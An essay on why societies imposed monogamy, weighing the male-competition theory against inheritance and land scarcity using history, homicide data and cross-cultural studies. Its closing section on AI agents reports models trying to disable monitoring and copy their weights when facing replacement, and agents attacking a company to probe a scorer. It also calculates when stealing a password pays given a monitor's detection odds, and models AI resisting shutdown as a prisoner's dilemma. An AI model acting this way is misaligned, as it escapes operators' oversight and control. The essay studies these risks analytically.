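Betzig's evidence about Roman emperors' sexual appetites needs caution, because the stories come from historians and biographers who often disliked the emperors. In a later chapter, reproduced in the B. H. Roberts Foundation's *Walter Scheidel reviews Greco-Roman attitudes towards monogamy and polygamy*, Scheidel allows for very considerable exaggeration. He also objects that Betzig ignores how the rule might have changed behaviour and that she picks an arbitrary date for the shift to real monogamy. He proposes a gradual change instead, in which sex with slaves declined as slavery did and affairs with servants became rarer later still. Births outside marriage were few by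 the nineteenth century, so the change must have been well advanced by then.

### The Church's marriage rules

Christianity adopted monogamy from Rome. Scheidel notes that the Gospels only imply a rejection of polygamy, and that Augustine, in the early fifth century, called monogamy a Roman custom. According to Betzig, after Constantine's conversion in the early fourth century, Christian Rome outlawed bigamy, limited the grounds for divorce and made it illegal to keep a wife and a concubine at once. In 393 a Roman law forbade Jews to enter plural marriages. Monogamy was therefore a centuries-old rule in most of the former empire before the medieval Church began to enforce it against kings.

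The Germanic kings who replaced Roman rulers in the west were harder to hold to monogamy. Dagobert I, who ruled the Franks in the seventh century, reportedly had three queens at once. The Church tried to suppress polygamy among the Germans and Slavs as it converted them, and then campaigned against divorce and concubines.

The Western Church also banned marriage between cousins and between other relatives until about 1500, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Roman Catholic Church ban in the Middle Ages loosened family ties* (2019). At its widest, in the eleventh century, the ban reached sixth cousins. If every couple has two children who grow up and marry, a person has 4 first cousins, 16 second cousins and 64 third cousins, but 4,096 sixth cousins. In theory, a villager would have found almost no one nearby to marry. In 1215 the Church cut the ban back to third cousins, which in this example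 reduces the total number of forbidden cousins from 5,460 to 84.

Kings had the most to lose from these rules. Lothar II, who ruled a kingdom between France and Germany, tried from 857 to leave his childless wife Theutberga for Waldrada, with whom he had a son. Pope Nicholas I refused to allow it. When Lothar died in 869, his son could not inherit, and his uncles divided the kingdom. In 1200 Pope Innocent III suspended church services across France because Philip II had left one queen and married another. The ban on marrying relatives could also help a king by giving him grounds to end a marriage. Louis VII of France used it in 1152 to annul his marriage to Eleanor of Aquitaine.

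Nobles were too few for this campaign to have helped many bachelors. If 1 per cent of men were nobles and each gave up two wives beyond the one allowed, only 2 men in every 100 would gain a wife. The campaign could still have reduced violence among nobles, who had most to gain from competing.

### What the Church gained

The anthropologist Jack Goody argued in *The Development of the Family and Marriage in Europe* (1983) that the Church profited from these rules. People without heirs were more likely to leave their land to it, and the bans on concubines, divorce and marriage between relatives all made heirs scarcer. If a wife has three children and half of all children die before they can inherit, one man in eight will have no surviving child and 42 per cent will have no surviving son. If he could have three more children with a second wife, the figures would fall to about 2 and 18 per cent.

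Betzig attributes the motive to family interests, since the monks and bishops were often younger brothers of the lords they disciplined and could inherit their father's estate if a lord had no heir. In both accounts the rules served people who wanted land, and a calmer society was at most a side effect. This version of the property explanation is specific to medieval Europe, where a powerful institution stood to inherit.

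The psychologist Kevin MacDonald sees the Church's struggle with the aristocracy as mainly political. In *The Establishment and Maintenance of Socially Imposed Monogamy in Western Europe* (1995), he argues that different political processes within a society can lead to imposed monogamy, and that neither evolutionary theory nor the environment determines the outcome. On this view, Europe could have remained polygynous if the balance of power between popes and kings had been slightly different. That would explain why imposed monogamy is so rare, but it makes the theory hard to test, because almost any history would be compatible with it.

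Henrich's book *The WEIRDest People in the World* (2020) treats monogamy as one part of what he calls the Church's Marriage and Family Program, which also included bans on marrying relatives. A commentator in *Cognitive bugs, alternative models, and new data* (2022) notes that Henrich draws on Goody here. Henrich accepts that the Church grew rich, but he puts more weight on the consequences of the rules, which broke up clans and tight networks of kin and pushed people to cooperate with strangers. *The Church, intensive kinship, and global psychological variation*, which Henrich wrote with Schulz, Bahrami-Rad and others, proposes that this helps explain why people in Western societies tend to be more individualistic and more trusting of strangers.

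These accounts can be partly reconciled, because the Church's rules could have had effects unrelated to its motives. But the Church's other marriage rules make it harder to credit monogamy with Western Europe's success. Eastern Orthodox Christians also had to be monogamous, although their Church restricted marriage between relatives less severely. If Western Europe succeeded because of its stricter limits on marrying relatives, monogamy does not explain the difference between it and the Orthodox world.

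### Did monogamous societies win?

The early record of competition between states is mixed. The kings of Macedon were polygamous, and in the fourth century BCE they defeated the monogamous cities of Greece and then conquered Persia. Germanic kings took power in the western Roman empire and later adopted monogamy from the people they had conquered, as part of their conversion to Christianity. In the seventh century, Arab armies brought Islam, which permits four wives, to Egypt, Syria and North Africa, Roman provinces where monogamy had been the rule. Polygynous empires in the Middle East, India and China remained rich and powerful for another thousand years.

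These were complex states with armies and commerce, the kind Henrich and colleagues' theory covers, so their record counts against a strong version of it. The record doesn't rule out a small advantage for monogamy, because rulers' harems are poor evidence of how ordinary men lived, and many other things decide wars. Scheidel cites a cross-cultural study by Peter Bretschneider in which polygynous societies were more successful in war with other groups.

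In the cross-cultural sample, 46 per cent of larger states impose monogamy, compared with 26 per cent of smaller states and about 10 per cent of chiefdoms, bands and tribes. Monogamy may have helped states grow, or large states may have been better able to impose it. Still, most larger states in the sample did not impose monogamy.

An unpublished study by Michael Price compared 156 modern countries and found that the monogamous ones were richer, more populous, less corrupt and less authoritarian. Scheidel objects that monogamy could be a neutral custom that spread alongside whatever made Western countries powerful. He thinks monogamy plausibly contributed to their success, but puts the burden of proof on anyone who claims it was necessary for that success or drove it.

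The order of events supports his caution. Western Europe had legally imposed monogamy for about a thousand years before it began to dominate other regions around 1500. An advantage can take a long time to accumulate, but the longer the delay, the more other changes could explain the result.

### Bans since 1880

The rule moved beyond Christian societies mostly in the last 150 years. Jews in northern Europe were an early exception, since a synod under Rabbi Gershom ben Judah had banned polygamy among them around 1000. Scheidel attributes the later spread to European settlement overseas and to imitation. The main bans he lists came in this order:

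| Country | Ban |
| --- | --- |
| Japan | From 1880 |
| Turkey | 1926 |
| Thailand | 1935 |
| China | 1953 (the Marriage Law dates from 1950) |
| India | 1955, for Hindus only |
| Tunisia | 1956 |
| Nepal | 1963 |

Henrich and colleagues also date China's ban to 1953, but the People's Republic banned bigamy and concubinage in its 1950 Marriage Law. The later date may come from the government's national campaign to enforce that law in 1953. The researchers' list also includes India without mentioning that the 1955 law left Muslim men free to have several wives.

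Copying supports the theory of male competition more or less strongly depending on why governments copy. The support is strong if they ban polygyny because they see that monogamous countries have less crime, or if the ban spreads because it helps the countries that adopt it. The support is weaker if governments copy everything that powerful countries do, including customs that contributed nothing to their power. Japan, for example, adopted the Western calendar in 1873, though few people would credit the calendar for Europe's wealth.

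Late adopters seem to have banned polygamy as part of copying European law wholesale. Turkey prohibited it when it adopted a civil code based on Switzerland's. Japan was rewriting its laws on European models, partly to persuade Western governments to revise unequal treaties, and its penal code of 1880 no longer recognised concubines. Emperor Meiji nevertheless continued to have children with his concubines. Scheidel finds no evidence that late adopters thought monogamy itself would make them more competitive.

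Henrich and colleagues could reply that a bundle of customs can spread because some of them are useful, even if governments don't understand why they work. That is a reasonable defence of cultural group selection as a process. But if monogamy spread as part of a bundle, its spread is not evidence that it was one of the useful customs. Better evidence would be that countries with more polygyny beforehand gained more from banning it, whatever other customs they copied.

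European rule alone did not always end polygyny. Most of sub-Saharan Africa was under colonial government for decades, yet Scheidel reports that 20 to 30 per cent of married men in the belt from Senegal to Tanzania are typically in polygynous marriages.

### Recent arguments over the law

The theory of male competition has become part of the legal argument for keeping old bans on polygamy. In 2011 the Supreme Court of British Columbia considered whether Canada's ban violated religious freedom. Henrich argued in an expert report that imposed monogamy reduces crime. The court upheld the ban because of the harm polygamy does to women, children and society, but ruled out prosecuting minors who marry into it.

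Canada had passed the ban in 1890, when Mormons from Utah were settling there, so the evidence on crime helped to defend the law but does not explain why it was passed. Some historians also doubt the story of progress behind such arguments. Ruediger (2020, *Polygyny and Monogamism in the Medieval West*) sees cultural bias in legal advice to the Canadian government that treated exclusive sexual intimacy as a principle needing no defence.

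Governments do not always move towards a ban. A constitutional challenge to polygyny in Uganda failed in July 2025. In Papua New Guinea, however, Prime Minister James Marape proposed in 2026 to outlaw polygyny by 2030. According to *Polygyny weakens female voices in PNG* (Mambon and Kaupa, 2026), 18.8 per cent of married women there are in polygynous unions, and the practice is spreading beyond the regions where it used to be concentrated.

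Marape's stated aims are to protect women and strengthen families, and he does not mention bachelors. Mambon and Kaupa's evidence is also about women. Among 9,625 married women surveyed from 2016 to 2018, those in polygynous unions were 5.2 percentage points less likely to have a say in all three household decisions the survey asked about, after controlling for age, education, wealth and region. The data cannot show whether polygyny caused the difference.

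If the proposal becomes law and the government enforces it, Papua New Guinea could provide a much better test of the effect on men than medieval Europe. Researchers could record men's ages at marriage and crime rates in each province beforehand, then see whether crime fell most where polygyny had been most common.

### Homicide in Europe

Long-run homicide records allow a rough test of whether European violence fell when the theory predicts. *Long-Term Historical Trends in Violent Crime* (Eisner 2003) collects about 390 local estimates of homicide from before national statistics began. In 1278, for example, a London court heard 145 homicide cases from the previous 25 years, or about six a year. If the city had 40,000 people, the rate was about 15 per 100,000 a year. The table shows Eisner's averages for four regions, with asterisks marking those based on fewer than five estimates.

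| Period | England | Netherlands and Belgium | Scandinavia | Italy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 13th–14th centuries | 23 | 47 | – | 56* |
| 15th century | – | 45 | 46 | 73* |
| 16th century | 7 | 25 | 21 | 47 |
| 1600–1649 | 6 | 6* | 24 | 32* |
| 1700–1749 | 2 | 7 | 3 | 12* |
| 1800–1824 | 2 | 2 | 1.0 | 18 |
| 1875–1899 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 5.5 |
| 1950–1974 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.3 |

Across western Europe, the average annual homicide rate per 100,000 people was 32 in the thirteenth and fourteenth centuries, 41 in the fifteenth, 11 in the seventeenth and 3.2 in the eighteenth. Most of the fall came at least three centuries after the Church forced kings like Philip II of France to obey its marriage rules, and more than a thousand years after Roman law limited ordinary men to one wife.

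No comparable figures exist from before the thirteenth century, so monogamy may already have reduced violence from an even higher level. The benefits may also have been slow to arrive, as the lasting effects of Australia's convict sex ratios suggest, but a theory that allows a delay of any length does not predict when they should appear.

Differences between regions are a bigger problem, since monogamy was the rule in all of them. In the sixteenth century Italy's homicide rate was almost seven times England's. As late as 1880–84, the district of Palermo had 45.1 homicides per 100,000 people and the district of Milan had 3.6. Whatever caused a twelvefold gap within one monogamous country could also have caused most of the decline over time.

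Marriage patterns in north-western Europe further weaken the theory. Many people there married late and a large proportion never married, a pattern that goes back to the Middle Ages in significant parts of western Europe, according to Broadstreet's *The Medieval Church and Western European Marriage Patterns*. Yet homicide fell first in the north-west. If bachelors were the main source of violence, a region with so many of them should have been among the last to become peaceful.

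The kind of violence that declined fits the theory. Eisner finds in *Modernity Strikes Back?* that long-run changes in violence came mainly from fights between men in public places, and his earlier survey found that killings by members of the elite fell disproportionately. But the change also fits several other explanations, including Protestantism and the sociologist Norbert Elias's theory that stronger states and closer economic ties taught people self-control. In Sweden and Finland, most of the decline came after about 1620, when the state was growing stronger but the limit of one wife per man had not changed.

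In *Hard numbers?*, Schwerhoff, Seebröker and colleagues reject the homicide figures, arguing that the sources are too varied and incomplete, and the population estimates too unreliable, to establish a decline. For example, doubling the population estimate for London in 1278 would halve the homicide rate to about 7. Eisner accepts that errors of 50 or 60 per cent are possible but considers them small compared with a fall of tenfold or more. Including missing cases would probably strengthen his conclusion by raising the early rates, because medieval courts tried only some killers. In Amsterdam, perhaps one homicide in ten led to a trial. Better medicine cannot explain the fall, most of which happened before the late nineteenth century.

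Even if Eisner is right about the size of the fall, the data don't show exactly when it happened. Popular graphs can hide this. For example, Our World in Data's *Homicide rates across Western Europe* (2026) plots each early estimate at the midpoint of a period that may cover many years. But dating errors of this kind are far too small to explain a delay of three centuries.

Homicide also rose again while the rule stayed the same. Between 1950–74 and 1975–94, the average rate doubled from 0.6 to 1.2 in Scandinavia and in the Netherlands and Belgium, and rose from 0.7 to 1.2 in England. Divorce became easier in the same decades, so supporters of the theory could argue that serial marriage had weakened the limit on successful men. That argument would need evidence that more men went without a partner as a result, and that those men committed the additional killings.

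## Cross-cultural tests: social peace or inherited property

The main rival to the theory of male competition is that monogamy keeps a family's property in one piece, and that a man may do better with one wife even if he can afford several. The two theories are hard to separate using European history, because the Church, the state and property law all shaped marriage there at once. Comparing societies around the world gives a broader test.

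### Dividing a farm

Suppose a man owns 12 hectares, which his sons will share equally. A household needs 1.5 hectares to feed the couple and another 1.5 for each child it raises to adulthood. With one wife he has two sons, who each inherit 6 hectares and raise three children, so he has six grandchildren. With three wives he has six sons, who inherit 2 hectares each. After feeding themselves and their wives, the sons have enough land left to raise only two children in total.

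Land is a rival form of wealth, so dividing it leaves less for each heir, whereas knowledge is non-rival and a father can teach six sons as much as two. In the example, dividing the farm sharply reduces the number of children it can support because every new household needs 1.5 hectares before it can raise anyone. Unclaimed land nearby changes the result. If each of the six sons can clear one more hectare, they raise one child each, and three wives give the man as many grandchildren as one wife would. If each can clear four, they raise 18 children in total. The theory therefore predicts polygyny where land is plentiful and monogamy where it is scarce.

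Fortunato and Archetti modeled this reasoning formally in *Evolution of monogamous marriage by maximization of inclusive fitness* (2010). Inclusive fitness counts a person's own offspring and those of relatives, weighted by how closely related they are. As Anderson and Bidner describe the model in *Integrating economic and evolutionary approaches to polygynous marriage*, each man chooses how many wives to seek and whether to leave his property to his wives' children or his sister's. Each woman chooses how many husbands to seek, which determines how sure a husband can be that her children are his. Monogamy can be advantageous either because splitting property among the children of several wives may destroy much of its value, or because women may be more faithful to a husband who leaves everything to their children.

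Fidelity matters because a man's sister's children are certainly his relatives, while his wife's children may not be. If he is the father of a share p of his wife's children, his average relatedness to them is p/2. His average relatedness to his sister's children is (1 + p²)/8, assuming that his mother was as faithful as his wife and that each child she had by another man had a different father. With p = 1, these values are 1/2 and 1/4. They are equal when p is about 0.27, so a man should favor his sister's children only if his wife's children are mostly not his. Mistaken paternity is far too rare for that in most societies. But a rise in p from 80 to 97 per cent increases his average relatedness to his wife's children by about a fifth, which could decide a close choice between one wife and two.

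An obvious difficulty for the theory is that a man can keep a farm whole without giving up any wives. In the example, he could have six sons and leave all 12 hectares to one, who could raise seven children. The theory works best where a father cannot easily disinherit a wife's sons, or where disinherited sons would fight their brother for the land. It also fits the customs of Greece and Rome, where a rich man's children by other partners had no claim on his estate.

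The example also leaves out daughters. If a man's daughters marry other landowners at no cost to him, extra wives give him more grandchildren through them without dividing the farm. The theory is more convincing where a bride needs a dowry, because daughters also reduce what is left for their brothers.

A bigger limitation of Fortunato and Archetti's model is that all the men in it are identical. Each man gets either the number of wives he seeks or none, and he cannot attract more wives by offering more. The model can show that monogamy benefits a typical landowner, but not why a man with a thousand hectares would stop at one wife.

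### Why the very rich may have few wives

The polygyny threshold model, in which women choose husbands by the share of wealth each can offer, predicts that such a man will have many wives. In *Greater wealth inequality, less polygyny*, Ross and colleagues also let men choose how many wives they want. A man's fitness in their model, meaning his success in producing offspring, can be written as

n^δ × g^γ × ((m − cn)/n)^μ

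where n is his number of wives, m is his rival wealth, g is his non-rival wealth and c is the cost of marrying each wife. The exponents μ and γ show how much each kind of wealth matters. The exponent δ shows how fast his fitness grows with the number of wives if the wealth per wife stays the same. If δ is 1, twice as many wives produce twice as many offspring. If it is less than 1, each additional wife adds less than the one before, even with no loss of wealth per wife. This could happen because a husband's time is limited or because co-wives come into conflict.

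Suppose μ is 0.4, each marriage costs a man half of a poor man's wealth, and men differ only in rival wealth. If δ is 1, a man with 20 times a poor man's wealth could attract 20 wives, because even the twentieth would do as well with him as with a poor man. If δ is 0.6, he could attract only five. Each would have seven times as much wealth as a poor man's wife, but a sixth woman would do better to marry a poor man.

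Polygyny also depends on how many men are rich, so a very unequal society can have less of it than a more equal one. The table compares two imaginary societies, each with 100 men and 100 women, in which a poor man's wealth is 1 and δ is 0.6. The Gini coefficient measures wealth inequality.

| Society | Rich men | Wealth of each rich man | Gini coefficient | Wives per rich man | Women with co-wives |
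| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Many fairly rich men | 20 | 3 | 0.23 | 2 | 40 |
| A few very rich men | 2 | 50 | 0.49 | 9 | 18 |

The second society is twice as unequal but has less than half as much polygyny. This result depends on diminishing returns to extra wives. If δ were 1, the two rich men could attract 50 wives each, and no other man would marry. Ross and colleagues therefore need both conditions to explain why polygyny declined as farming societies became more unequal.

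Ross and colleagues looked for these conditions in 11,813 individual records from 29 populations. Among horticulturalists and among people who combine farming with herding, greater inequality of wealth went with more polygyny, as the older model predicts. Across all 29 populations, inequality and polygyny had no overall relationship. Stratified agricultural societies had proportionally fewer men rich enough to attract a second wife. The very richest men also had fewer wives than their wealth alone would predict.

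The evidence on agricultural societies comes from only four populations, in Bangladesh, England, Germany and Poland. The three European populations had long been Christian, and their laws already limited every man to one wife. Their lack of polygyny could therefore result from the rule that the theory is meant to explain. Ross and colleagues partly avoid this problem by counting men who remarried as polygynous, reasoning that the children of each wife compete for the same father's property. But remarrying after a wife's death may bring very different returns from having two wives at once.

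The model also assumes that all women are identical. Anderson and Bidner describe research by Gould and colleagues in which polygyny declines because women come to differ more in their ability to raise successful children, and men come to prefer one wife with greater ability to several with less. That explanation suits modern economies, where schooling matters greatly, better than ancient farming societies.

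Even if the model is right, it explains why most men have one wife but not why a society would forbid a second, since men who gain nothing from another wife don't need a law to stop them. In almost all of the 29 populations, men who married more often also had more offspring, so some men still had a reason to break the rule. The inheritance theory therefore needs someone who gains from enforcing monogamy. A bride's father might insist on it before handing over a dowry, so that his daughter's children inherit. Ross and colleagues suggest that once monogamy suited much of the population, leaders could impose it more easily, or people could simply copy what most others did. Lagerlöf's model, in which an elite limits its own number of wives to avoid a revolt, could also explain the enforcement.

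### Shared ancestry

Because many societies are offshoots of one another, customs can seem linked when they are not. Suppose one monogamous farming people splits into ten societies and one polygynous herding people also splits into ten. Farming and monogamy go together perfectly across the 20 societies, but there are only two independent cases, so the match could easily be a coincidence. Phylogenetic methods use a family tree of societies to discount the resemblance between closely related societies.

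*Explaining marriage patterns in a globally representative sample* (Minocher, Duda and Jaeggi, 2019) applied such a tree, combined from 388 smaller trees based on genes and languages, to all 186 societies in the Standard Cross-Cultural Sample. Ancestry explained about twice as much of the variation in polygyny as all eleven social and environmental conditions tested as predictors. For example, most East Asian and Pacific societies in the sample have little polygyny, while many African ones have a lot.

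Related societies often live close together, so the variation that the tree explains also includes the effects of copying neighbours' customs and of unmeasured features of the environment. Minocher and colleagues warn against treating it all as inherited culture.

Of the eleven conditions, disease and the frequency of assault had the strongest links with polygyny. The link with assault could mean that polygyny leads to violence, as the theory of male competition holds, or that violence leads to polygyny. Minocher and colleagues note that earlier researchers took the link as evidence that men gain wives by fighting other men or coercing women. If so, banning polygyny might do little about the violence. In addition, the study measured how common polygyny is, not whether a rule forbids it.

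Disease appears in two opposite arguments. One is that where infections are common, women gain more from sharing an unusually healthy husband, so disease encourages polygyny. The other comes from Chris Bauch and Richard McElreath's 2016 simulation of sexually transmitted infections. These infections die out in small groups, where polygyny does well, but persist in large groups and reduce fertility, especially among polygynists and their wives. Monogamists in large groups therefore gain by punishing men who take several wives. This would explain why the rule appeared mostly in larger societies and, unlike the inheritance theory, why people enforce it on others. But a marriage rule protects people from infection only if it changes whom they have sex with, so Roman husbands who visited prostitutes would have kept spreading infections despite having only one wife.

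### The 2026 comparison

The most direct test of the two main theories is a 2026 PNAS study by Šaffa, Jaeggi, Zrzavý and Duda. It combined phylogenetic methods with explicit causal models and, according to Swissinfo's *Konkurrenz um Erbe förderte laut Studie die Monogamie*, covered 186 societies.

A causal model of this kind starts with a diagram in which arrows run from each supposed cause to its effects. Researchers use the diagram to decide what to hold constant. For example, Gaddy and colleagues suggest that polygyny could create class tension where only the richest men can practise it, even if every man marries. A test of whether polygyny causes conflict has to hold wealth inequality constant if inequality causes both, but not if it results from polygyny. The diagram makes these assumptions explicit but cannot show that they are correct.

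According to the University of South Bohemia, monogamy was closely associated with private ownership of agricultural land and with ecological conditions that make land scarce. Evidence for the theory of social peace was weak and inconsistent. Monogamy did not reliably reduce violence or increase cooperation in complex societies, the only ones to which Henrich and colleagues apply their theory.

Swissinfo also reports that monogamy arose several times, independently, in different cultures and language families facing a similar scarcity. Duda argues in the University of South Bohemia's *Monogamy arose due to inheritance, not due to social stability* that both theories had relied mainly on European history. Independent origins elsewhere make it harder to treat monogamy as a peculiarity that began in Greece and Rome and spread. They also count against MacDonald's view that the environment does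 not determine whether a society imposes monogamy.

The university describes the support for the inheritance theory as strong but does not say how large the effects are. Even if the association is close, imperial China is an important exception. Farmland there was scarce and mostly private, and the sons of concubines generally inherited equal shares with the sons of the wife. A rich man who took concubines therefore divided his estate among more heirs, contrary to the theory. China distinguished a single principal wife from concubines, but this did not keep the land together.

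### Other ways to limit heirs

If the inheritance theory is right, families who fear dividing their property should also limit heirs in other ways. Some farming families in the Himalayas do this by marrying several brothers to one wife, which keeps the farm undivided in the next generation. They also send surplus sons to monasteries. *Religious celibacy is linked to marriage and wealth transmission practices* (Šaffa, Sherbaji and Mace, 2026) cites reports that up to two-thirds of the single men in one community in Ladakh were monks, and that 19 per cent of the women in the Nepalese village of Sama were nuns.

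A wider test of the idea used data on 352 societies. In the model, polygyny lowers the odds that a society has lifelong religious celibacy by about two-thirds (90 per cent interval 41 to 83 per cent). This fits the inheritance theory, since a family that limits its heirs through monogamy may also limit them by having a celibate son. The evidence is weakest on the inheritance of land, which matters most to the theory. Passing land from one generation to the next was associated with 1.6 times the odds of celibacy, but the interval ran from 0.85 to 2.9, so the effect could be large or absent.

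Buddhist and Christian societies account for most of the patterns. Both religions spread widely and brought monasteries with them, so a society could have celibate monks because of its religion even if its families had no difficulty with inheritance. A phylogenetic tree based on language cannot fully correct for the spread of a religion across language boundaries, although Šaffa and colleagues also allowed for differences between religions.

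The association between celibacy and monogamy is awkward for the theory of male competition. If societies adopted monogamy to reduce the number of unmarried men, it is odd that they were also more likely to create institutions that keep men unmarried for life. A defender could reasonably reply that monks are a special case, because they have given up competing for wives and live under supervision. That reply implies that the number of bachelors matters less than what they are competing for.

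### Can both theories be right?

Ross and colleagues suggest in *Greater wealth inequality, less polygyny* that both theories could be true, with monogamy starting because it suited individuals and spreading because it benefited groups. A combined theory also predicts the association between monogamy and private land, so that association doesn't count against cultural group selection.

Correcting for shared ancestry can also hide the spread that group selection predicts. Suppose a monogamous people prospers and splits into 20 societies, while four polygynous neighbours disappear. Group selection would produce this pattern, but a phylogenetic analysis gives little extra weight to the 20 societies because they all inherited monogamy from the same ancestor. If a fifth neighbour copies the custom, the analysis may attribute that resemblance to shared ancestry too, since neighbours are often related.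 Minocher and colleagues say their own analysis can detect what causes marriage patterns to arise but not what maintains them. If the same is true of the PNAS study, its findings about land mostly concern how monogamy began.

The finding about violence and cooperation is a more serious problem for group selection. If monogamy does not make societies more peaceful or cooperative, it does not give them the kind of advantage Henrich and colleagues propose, however the custom began. The case against their theory therefore depends mainly on how well the study could detect such a benefit.

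It is difficult to test whether imposed monogamy reduces violence in large states using the Standard Cross-Cultural Sample, because most of its 186 societies are small. At most 27 of them prescribe monogamy, and not all of those are large states. Suppose a sample contains 25 large states, of which 11 impose monogamy, and violence is common in three of the 11 and in seven of the other 14. The monogamous states would then be violent about half as often (27 against 50 per cent). That would be a very large benefit, but the standard error of the difference would be about 19 points, so a gap of 23 points could easily be chance. Adding more bands and villages would help researchers estimate the effects of land and ancestry, but would help little in estimating how the rule affects states with armies and commerce.

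Comparisons of surviving societies may also understate the benefit of monogamy. If polygyny weakened some states so badly that their neighbours conquered them before ethnographers could describe them, the polygynous states that remain would be the ones that coped with it best. This is hard to test, and a theory that relies on societies missing from the record has weak support.

The inheritance theory also has trouble explaining how monogamy spread and lasted. European settlers in North America and Australia kept the rule where land was plentiful, at least for them. Japan, Turkey and China banned polygyny as they were trying to industrialise, which makes farmland a smaller part of wealth. In each case, monogamy continued or spread for some reason other than a shortage of land. Group benefits could be the reason, but so could habit, religion or imitation of powerful countries.

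Histories that date each change could distinguish the explanations better than a single description of each society. If property led to imposed monogamy, private ownership of scarce land should usually come before the rule, and neighbours with plenty of land should be slow to adopt it. If monogamy spread because it benefited groups, monogamous states should have grown faster or lost fewer wars than similar polygynous states. Researchers would also need to record the states that disappeared, since the advantage may show up only when survivors are compared with them.

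## What the case suggests about governing AI agents

An AI agent is a program that carries out multi-step tasks using tools such as a web browser or a company's computer systems. Some researchers fear that capable agents will seek power, acting to gain or keep resources, access or influence beyond what their users intended. If limiting men to one wife each can make them less competitive, rules might similarly make agents less likely to seek power. The comparison only helps if an agent's conduct depends on what it stands to gain, and some well-known scientists think the fear rests on a mistake about where the wish for power comes from.

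### Evolved drives and useful means

The psychologist Steven Pinker makes this objection in Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots* (2018). He defines intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal, and argues that the goal must come from elsewhere. In humans it came from natural selection, a competitive process that combined reasoning with the desire to beat rivals and amass resources. An engineered system has no such history, and could use all its ingenuity to serve people. Pinker says in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* that gloomy predictions about AI "project a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence.

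The AI researcher Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador make a similar argument in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019). They write that intelligence no more creates a drive to dominate than horns do. Female Asian elephants, they point out, live in cooperative groups without clear hierarchies, while the males often fight because only the strongest can mate. LeCun and Zador conclude that dominance has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence. But payoffs could explain the elephants' behavior just as well, because only the males can win mates by fighting.

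The usual reply is that power is useful for most goals, whatever their origin. An agent that books flights can book more of them if it has more money and access, and none if somebody switches it off. This idea, called instrumental convergence, is central to the argument of *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026). The paper cites tests in which models that faced replacement tried to disable their monitoring or to copy what they took to be their own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to another server. The tests gave the models a reason to resist, so they are better evidence that such behaviour is possible than that it is common.

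An act that looks like a bid for power can have a narrow aim. When OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, they seemed to be trying mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked, not to steal answer keys, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

Commenters on *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling* complain that Pinker has argued about AI for years without engaging with instrumental convergence. His partial answer is that balancing conflicting goals is part of intelligence, so a system clever enough to be dangerous would not flood a town just to keep the water behind a dam at the right level. But a system can know what people want without aiming at it, just as a burglar knows that the owner wants to keep the silver. Pinker's other answer, that engineers test systems before relying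 on them, is stronger, provided that a system behaves the same way during a test as afterwards.

Training can also produce something like a drive without any evolution. Salib and Goldstein describe an experiment in which a system learned to collect apples in a simulated world where it also needed shields against monsters. When the researchers moved it to a world without monsters, it kept collecting shields. It had learned to treat a useful means as an end, much as natural selection left humans wanting food and comfort for their own sake. A separate dispute is whether AI systems might undergo real selection in future. A paper in PNAS warned of "Evolvable AI", and the philosopher Maarten Boudry, who had argued for a more relaxed view with Simon Friederich, answers it in *What Does AI Want?*.

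### What the human case adds

A ban on polygyny does not change men's inherited drives. If similar men commit less crime under a ban, their conduct must depend on payoffs as well as drives. Records of individual men support this more directly than comparisons of societies do. Arrests of first-time fathers in Washington State fell early in the pregnancy, though the men's evolutionary history had not changed.

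If drives alone don't determine how men behave, an AI agent without an evolved drive for power may still seek it wherever doing so is rewarded. But if incentives matter, the people who set an agent's tasks and limits can make power-seeking less worthwhile without first understanding what goes on inside the model.

Suppose an agent has a 50 per cent chance of finishing a task with its existing access and a 90 per cent chance if it takes someone else's password. If a monitor catches the agent, the task fails. Taking the password improves the agent's chances whenever the risk of detection is below 44 per cent. If the task is easy and the agent would succeed 95 per cent of the time without the password, taking it never helps. If the task is impossible without the password, taking it improves the agent's chances unless detection is certain. The agent facing the impossible task resembles the man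 in the worked gamble who has almost no hope of a wife, although the calculation does not involve dominance.

The example assumes that the agent reliably chooses whatever best serves its goal. Pinker could fairly say that nobody has to build a system like that, but many companies are trying to build agents that finish difficult tasks without supervision, and persistence in pursuing a goal is a large part of what they are selling.

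### A cap on the prize

A limit on wives caps what a man can win, whatever his motives. The equivalent for an AI agent would be a fixed budget, a set amount of computing power, or a password that expires when the task ends. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers who design rules for groups of software agents distinguish regimentation, meaning hard constraints on what an agent can do, from monitoring and sanctions. Marriage law uses both kinds of control, since a registrar can make a second marriage legally impossible by refusing to record it, and a court can jail a bigamist afterwards.

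Salib and Goldstein propose to limit how AI systems use resources more than how much they own. A system could hold property, but the law could stop recognising its property and contracts if it used its wealth to become better at harming humans. It could still grow very rich. Imposed monogamy had a similar gap, because it limited how many wives a man could have but not how much land.

Capping one resource can push competition towards another. The Roman limit on wives, for example, may have led men to compete for slave women instead. An agent with a small budget could still persuade people to act for it or make them promises. Salib and Goldstein expect reasonably capable systems to try this even if they have no legal rights.

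As in the worked gamble, the effect of capping the prize depends partly on how much is lost by failing. An agent that fails usually loses only a task, and its owner can restart it right away. Its gambles are therefore closer to theft than to raiding, so limiting the prize should matter more for agents than for desperate men.

The cap also has to apply to something other people can see. Neighbours will notice a second wife, but people are much less likely to notice that an agent has kept a copy of a password.

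### A tolerable outcome for losers

Salib and Goldstein ask what would happen if a company built a human-level AI system whose goals only partly matched its own. The company would want to replace it with a closer match, since a system that shares 80 per cent of its owner's goals is worth much more than one that shares 40 per cent. The system could not pursue its goals after being replaced, so it would have reason to resist. They model this as a game in which each side can attack the other or leave it alone. An attack is an attempt to disable the other side permanently, which for humans includes shutting the system down or retraining it.

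| | AI leaves humans alone | AI attacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Humans leave AI alone | 3,000 each | Humans 0, AI 5,000 |
| Humans attack | Humans 5,000, AI 0 | 1,000 each |

In this prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by attacking, whatever the other side does. Attacking a peaceful opponent brings 5,000 instead of 3,000, and attacking a hostile one brings 1,000 instead of nothing. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although both would have preferred the 3,000 each from peace.

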